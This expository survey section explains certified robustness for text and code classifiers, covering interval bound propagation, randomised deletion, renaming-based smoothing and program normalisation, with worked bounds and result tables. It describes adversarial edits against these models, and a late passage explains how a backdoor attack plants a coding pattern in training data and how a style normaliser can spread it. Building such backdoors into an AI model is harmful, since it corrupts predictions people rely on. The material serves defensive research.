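If the certified bound on the cross-entropy is below 0.69, no allowed change causes an error, including changes that no attack has tried. If the bound is higher, the model may be vulnerable or the bound may be loose. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and with a certificate. The true robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack.

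Training on programs can also avoid the search if software first rewrites every version of a program into the same form, because the model then reads the same input whichever edits the adversary chose.

### Interval bounds on one neuron

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces each number inside a network with an interval that is certain to contain it. Suppose a model reads a single word, and the adversary may replace "good", with embedding (0.4, 0.1), by "fine", with embedding (0.6, 0.3). The smallest box around both words lets the first coordinate x₁ range from 0.4 to 0.6 and the second coordinate x₂ from 0.1 to 0.3. A neuron computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5. Its value is highest when x₁ is as large as possible and x₂, which has a negative weight, is as small as possible:

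upper bound = 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.4

lower bound = 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.4

A larger input to a ReLU never gives a smaller output, so applying the ReLU to both ends of the interval gives valid bounds on its output, again 0.4 and 1.4. The next layer takes these intervals as input, and so on up to the loss. The whole calculation takes about as much compute as running the network twice, however many versions of the input there are.

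The bounds can be much too wide. The neuron's actual value is 1.0 for "good" and 0.8 for "fine". If the model classifies a text as positive whenever this value exceeds 0.7, it is robust to the swap. IBP can't certify that, because its lower bound is 0.4. That bound comes from the corner (0.4, 0.3) of the box, which matches neither word.

IBP also ignores dependencies between neurons' outputs. If two neurons always output the same number between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but IBP gives it an interval from −1 to 1. These errors build up from layer to layer.

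### Certified training for word substitutions

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) used such boxes to certify text classifiers in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. Their adversary may replace every word in a film review with a similar one, so the median IMDB review has 10³¹ possible versions. In the attack they started from, changing one word could affect which changes were allowed elsewhere. They removed this interaction by using the original text to fix each word's list of replacements, so one box per word covers all the combinations.

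Their training minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the IBP bound:

(1 − κ) × loss on the original + κ × upper bound on the worst loss

The weight κ and the size of the boxes start at 0 and grow during training. Lowering an upper bound is a safe way to lower the worst loss, since the worst loss can never exceed the bound. The next table compares accuracy under a genetic attack with certified accuracy on 1,000 reviews.

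| Training | Convolutional: attack | Convolutional: certified | Recurrent: attack | Recurrent: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Four random versions of each review added | 35.2% | 0.3% | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| IBP bound | 75.0% | 74.2% | 64.7% | 63.0% |

Robust accuracy on these reviews lies between 74.2% and 75.0% for the convolutional network trained on the bound, and between 0.3% and 35.2% for the one trained on random versions, a range too wide to be useful. IBP gives useful certificates only for networks trained to make its intervals narrow. Part of that training adjusts an extra layer that rearranges the word vectors so that a box fits more closely around similar words. Without this layer, Jia and colleagues could certify at most 52.2% of their development set.

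Certifying the 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while attacking them took over three hours. The method lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. Dong and colleagues' convex-hull training later reached 78.2% accuracy with a convolutional network under a genetic attack, but without a certificate.

### A check against every possible typo

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, limited the adversary to a few substitutions per text. For up to three substitutions, they took every version with a single change and made that change three times as large. A text with three changes is the average of three such points, so the convex hull of the enlarged points and the original contains every allowed version. A box around every position would be far too large, because it would let the adversary change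 all positions at once.

They also compute the first layer's output at each point separately and take the lowest and highest values. For the one-word example, this gives an interval from 0.8 to 1.0, which is narrow enough for a certificate.

The experiment uses short film-review sentences from SST, and the adversary may replace up to three characters with neighbours on the keyboard. Each sentence has at most 1,436,026 allowed versions, which is few enough to enumerate, so the experiment shows the true robust accuracy as well as the estimates.

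| Training | No changes | HotFlip attack | Every version tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Random typos | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| Adversarial, with HotFlip | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| IBP bound | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Adversarial training gives about a third of the robust accuracy of training on the bound, although it scores slightly higher when tested with HotFlip. HotFlip had also served as the inner maximisation during training, and the network had learned to withstand little else. For example, HotFlip failed to change the prediction for "you've seen them a million times", but replacing "seen" with "sern" changes it.

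The gap depends on the size of the allowed set. When the adversary could only swap synonyms, a sentence had at most 5,136 versions. The adversarially trained network then scored 76.8% under HotFlip and 74.6% under enumeration, close to the 76.5% for training on the bound. Program edits produce far larger sets than either.

Huang and colleagues used networks with few layers and expected the bounds to loosen with depth. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) confirmed this, reporting that IBP gave no usable result on the language model BERT because the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers. Its own method certified 76.45% on IMDB.

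### Searching some edits and bounding the rest

Intervals suit substitutions, which leave every other character where it was. Deleting a character moves all the later ones, and a box large enough to cover that would be useless. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, therefore divide the edits into two groups. Their method, A3T, searches over deletions, insertions, duplications and swaps of neighbouring characters. Around each string z that the search returns, it bounds the effect of all allowed substitutions:

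estimated worst loss = max over z found by the search of (upper bound over substitutions in z)

Ramakrishnan and colleagues divide the work similarly, enumerating structural edits and using gradients to choose names, but their gradient step gives an estimate rather than a bound.

The combined value is not a certificate, because it can be lower than the true worst-case loss. Suppose the search returns one string. Substitutions can raise its loss to 0.8, and the bound is 1.0. That bound is too high if no other string has a worst loss above 0.8, but too low if the search missed a string with a worst loss of 1.5.

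It still makes a good training objective. The table shows accuracy on film-review sentences, computed by enumerating all allowed versions of each sentence. In the first test, the adversary may delete two common words such as "the", duplicate two words and replace two with synonyms. In the second, it may insert one character and replace one.

| Training | Word edits | Character edits |
|---|---|---|
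| Ordinary | 42.4% | 24.4% |
| Random edits | 46.2% | 33.8% |
| HotFlip search | 51.0% | 33.4% |
| HotFlip search with bounds | 55.1% | 44.7% |
| Full search with bounds | 59.8% | 55.2% |

Full search with bounds beat HotFlip training by an average of 6.7 points over nine such settings. Part of this gain comes from the fuller search, since adding bounds to the HotFlip search gives a smaller gain. Accuracy on unaltered sentences fell by about five points in both tests above.

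Zhang and colleagues don't allow two edits to touch the same characters. This rules out the case that makes sequences of program edits hard, in which one edit creates the code that the next one changes.

### Randomised deletion

Randomised smoothing gives certificates without needing access to the network's internals. It classifies many randomly altered copies of the input and outputs the most common answer. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023; a different Huang) adapted it to byte sequences in *RS-Del*. RS-Del deletes each byte of a file with probability p, and the malware detector MalConv labels what remains.

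The certificate is easiest to see when the adversary overwrites r bytes. With probability pʳ, the deletion removes all r of them, and what remains is exactly what would have remained of the original file. The overwriting can therefore matter in at most a share 1 − pʳ of the copies. If the detector labels a share μ of the original's copies as malicious, then

share for the altered file ≥ μ − (1 − pʳ)

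The answer cannot change while the right-hand side is at least one half. Huang and colleagues prove the same bound for any mixture of r insertions, deletions and overwritten bytes. Solving for r gives the certified radius:

r = log(1.5 − μ) / log p, rounded down

With p = 0.995 and μ = 0.98, the radius is 130 bytes. Computing μ exactly would take too long, so the software estimates it from a sample of copies, and the certificate therefore holds only with high probability.

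Even a perfectly confident detector, with μ = 1, gets a radius of only 138 bytes at this deletion rate. That limit is almost exactly what the experiments reached:

| Share of bytes deleted | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified radius | Largest radius the formula allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes | 6 bytes |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 138 bytes |
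| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 692 bytes |

The detector is already about as confident as it needs to be, so certifying against more byte edits requires deleting more of each file. Accuracy drops sharply when 99.9% is deleted. With 99.5% deleted, the detector was both correct and certified against 128 byte edits on 91% of the test files. The proof took about a thousand runs of the detector per file, while trying every version would take more than 10³⁰⁸.

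A single program edit can exceed the median certified radius of 137 bytes, which is about 0.06% of a file. Replacing an eight-letter name that occurs 20 times in a source file with an unrelated one can change 160 bytes, and inserting an unused function or moving a block of code can change thousands. When Huang and colleagues ran six published attacks with no limit on the number of edits, four went well beyond the certified distance. Smoothing still lowered the success rate of four of the six attacks, with a drop of 20 percentage points for one that moves code within the file.

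The radius can count machine instructions instead of bytes, so that rewriting a whole instruction counts as one edit. But any count of edits is a poor measure for programs, because the certificate also covers small edits that change what a program does, such as replacing `<` with `<=`.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) varies the deletion rate with the length of the text, since long texts stay recognisable after heavier deletion. On language tasks, this increased the median number of texts that a certificate covers by up to 30 orders of magnitude.

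### A certificate for renaming

Smoothing by renaming avoids the problem of counting bytes, because every occurrence of a name changes together and a variable that occurs 20 times counts as one change. *On-the-fly Improving Performance of Deep Code Models via Input Denoising* (2023) renamed identifiers at random to judge whether a model's prediction was likely to be wrong. In *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, Han, Song and colleagues (2026) used random renaming to produce a robustness certificate, which they describe as the first for neural models of code. Their method, EnBecome, creates many versions of a program, each time picking 90% of the identifiers at random and inserting, replacing or deleting characters in them. The model labels each version, and the majority label becomes the prediction.

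For defect detection, the average success rate of attacks fell from 42.43% to 9.74%, while accuracy fell by only 0.29%. The certified radius averaged 1.63 identifiers, so the proof typically covers an adversary who renames one or two. In the paper's opening example, renaming two parameters of a faulty function, `nbits` to `mp3` and `inverse` to `CPUArchState`, makes CodeBERT overlook the fault. The certificate does not cover dead code, loops or any other structural edit.

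### Components and normal forms

Wang and colleagues start from the edits themselves. Their PSPACE-hardness proof uses a graph in which each arrow is an edit. Two programs are in the same component of this graph if a chain of arrows connects them, regardless of which way each arrow points.

A classifier is robust on every program in a component exactly when it gives them all the same label. If all the labels agree, no edit can change the prediction, because edits never lead out of a component. If two programs have different labels, the chain between them contains two neighbours with different labels, and a single edit turns one of these into the other.

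Normalise-and-predict meets this condition by construction. Before both training and prediction, a normaliser replaces each program with its normal form, a fixed member of the program's component. The adversary can apply any number of edits in any order, and the model still receives the same input. The model doesn't have to be differentiable, so the method works for random forests as well as neural networks.

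Normalising can also make the learning problem easier. Suppose malware can call either of two interchangeable functions. A linear model that treats them as separate features adds both weights when a program calls both, even though calling both means no more than calling one. Wang and colleagues construct a case in which a linear model can be both accurate and robust only if the two functions are merged into one feature.

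The drawback is that the model can no longer distinguish between programs in the same component. A longer list of edits may join separate components, which can lower the best possible accuracy but never raise it. Jia and colleagues considered the same idea for words and rejected it. When they grouped all words connected by chains of similar words, one group contained 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

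### Reversible and one-way edits

Wang and colleagues prove that when edits are reversible, adversarial training, which aims for the highest robust accuracy directly, can't do better than a model that must ignore all differences within a component. Edits are reversible if, whenever edits lead from x to z, other edits lead from z back to x.

To prove this, suppose a classifier uses two labels within a component. At least one of them is wrong for any given program there, and the adversary can edit the program until the classifier gives it that wrong label. The classifier is then robustly correct on no program in the component, so giving them all the same label cannot be worse. If one author wrote 60% of the programs in a component and another wrote 40%, the best robust accuracy on it is 60% with either method.

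The theorem compares the best possible classifiers under the zero-one loss, assuming the frequency of every program is known. It doesn't show which method will train the better network from 1,428 files.

With one-way edits, normalising can be much worse. Wang and colleagues give an example with three programs, each with a different correct label:

| Program | Share of inputs | Edits can turn it into |
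|---|---|---|
| x | 0.02 | z₁ or z₂ |
| z₁ | 0.49 | Nothing else |
| z₂ | 0.49 | Nothing else |

x, z₁ and z₂ are all in one component, because x connects z₁ to z₂. Normalise-and-predict gives all three the same label, so its accuracy is at most 0.49. But the adversary cannot turn z₁ into z₂, so a classifier that labels both correctly has a robust accuracy of 0.98, even though it fails on x.

Wang and colleagues say that behaviour-preserving changes are reversible by default, because if x is equivalent to z, then z is equivalent to x. This holds for the set of all equivalent programs, but a particular list of edits may not include the reverse of each one. Their own list includes replacing `int` with the larger type `long` and removing functions that nothing calls, but not the reverse edits. They suggest normalising the reversible edits and using adversarial training for the rest, and leave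 experiments on the combination to future work.

### Why the practical normaliser is heuristic

Finding an exact normal form would require exploring the whole component, which can grow exponentially with the number of edits. Wang and colleagues' program FastNorm instead scores each program by counting 16 kinds of feature, such as `for` loops and C-style print commands. It applies only edits that lower the score and stops when no such edit remains. Each edit lowers the score by at least 1, so a program with three `for` loops, two C-style print commands and no other counted feature needs at most five edits.

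This is a greedy descent, and it can give different results for two versions of the same program. If one edit blocks another, for example, the result depends on which is applied first. The model then receives different inputs and may give different labels, so the guarantee no longer holds.

FastNorm also covers only 35 of the 42 edits in Quiring and colleagues' attack on authorship models. It leaves out replacing a function call with the function's body, which is hard to do safely in large projects. It leaves out renaming too, because names provide much of the evidence about who wrote a program.

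### Results on authorship

The experiments used 1,632 C++ files in which 204 programmers each solved the same eight competition problems. The models trained on solutions to seven problems and had to identify who wrote each solution to the eighth. Behaviour alone wouldn't reveal this, since every correct solution to a problem does the same thing. If the listed edits could turn any program into any equivalent one, the model could only guess.

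The table shows accuracy under Quiring and colleagues' tree search with different lists of edits. The adaptive attack starts from the normalised program and uses only the seven edits that FastNorm does not cover.

| Attack | Normalised recurrent network | Normalised random forest | Adversarially trained recurrent network | Undefended recurrent network | Undefended random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
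| None | 78.7% | 76.1% | 76.7% | 88.4% | 90.4% |
| The 35 normalised edits | 73.7% | 72.3% | 30.8% | 21.1% | 13.2% |
| All 42 edits | 71.5% | 70.2% | 25.1% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Adaptive | 49.9% | 37.3% | 26.2% | 21.1% | 10.2% |

Against all 42 edits, the normalised recurrent network is 70.6 points more accurate than the undefended one and 46.4 points more accurate than the adversarially trained one. If FastNorm were an exact normaliser, the 35 edits it covers would have no effect. Instead, they lower the accuracy of the two normalised models by 5.0 and 3.8 points, which measures how often FastNorm fails to reduce two versions of a program to the same form.

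The adaptive attack measures robustness more accurately. An adversary with all 42 edits could in most cases first bring a program close to its normal form and then apply the other seven, so it should do at least as much damage as the adaptive attack. The tree search over all 42 edits did far less, so it must have missed many damaging sequences. The normalised recurrent network's robust accuracy is therefore at most 49.9%, and its measured lead over adversarial training shrinks to about 25 points when each is judged by the strongest attack on it.

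The adversarially trained network was also at a disadvantage, because Wang and colleagues had cut down the search in its training to save time. It reached about 60% against that weaker search. The comparison shows that normalising was the better use of a limited computing budget, but not how well adversarial training would do with a full search. Both defences lowered accuracy on unaltered programs by roughly the same amount, about 10 to 12 points for the recurrent network.

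### Normalisers in 2025 and 2026

Normalising only at prediction time can make a model perform worse. Li and colleagues fine-tuned vulnerability detectors on code that followed one rule for spaces and line breaks, then tested them on code that followed others. The detectors generally did best when the rules matched, and a mismatch made them significantly worse.

It is easy to make mistakes when writing a normaliser. *Style, Not Self* (2026) studies whether language models can tell which model wrote a piece of Python. Its normaliser, unlike FastNorm, is meant to erase clues to authorship. It removes comments and type annotations and renames local variables to v₀, v₁ and so on. The first version did not rename nested functions or the parameters of lambdas (small unnamed functions), and the next broke imports inside function bodies. An adversary could use the first mistake to keep a misleading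 name in the program, while the second changes what the program does.

A normaliser can help an attacker who has tampered with the training data. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a coding pattern to some training programs and gives them a wrong label, so that the model learns to give that label to programs with the pattern. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) finds that imposing a uniform style had very limited success as a defence. If the imposed style includes that pattern, the defence spreads it to more programs and strengthens the attack.

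*Fool Me If You Can* (2026) reports that the robustness of models that compare compiled programs depends heavily on the whole processing pipeline, including normalisation and the features the models use. For instance, models that rely on a program's control-flow graph fail when an edit rearranges that graph.

*Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (2026) replaces the normaliser with training that teaches a model to give similar vectors to versions of a program that differ in variable names, the form of a loop or the order of two branches. No one has to write rules that rewrite every version into a single form, but the vectors can still differ slightly, so an adversary can still search for a version that changes the prediction.
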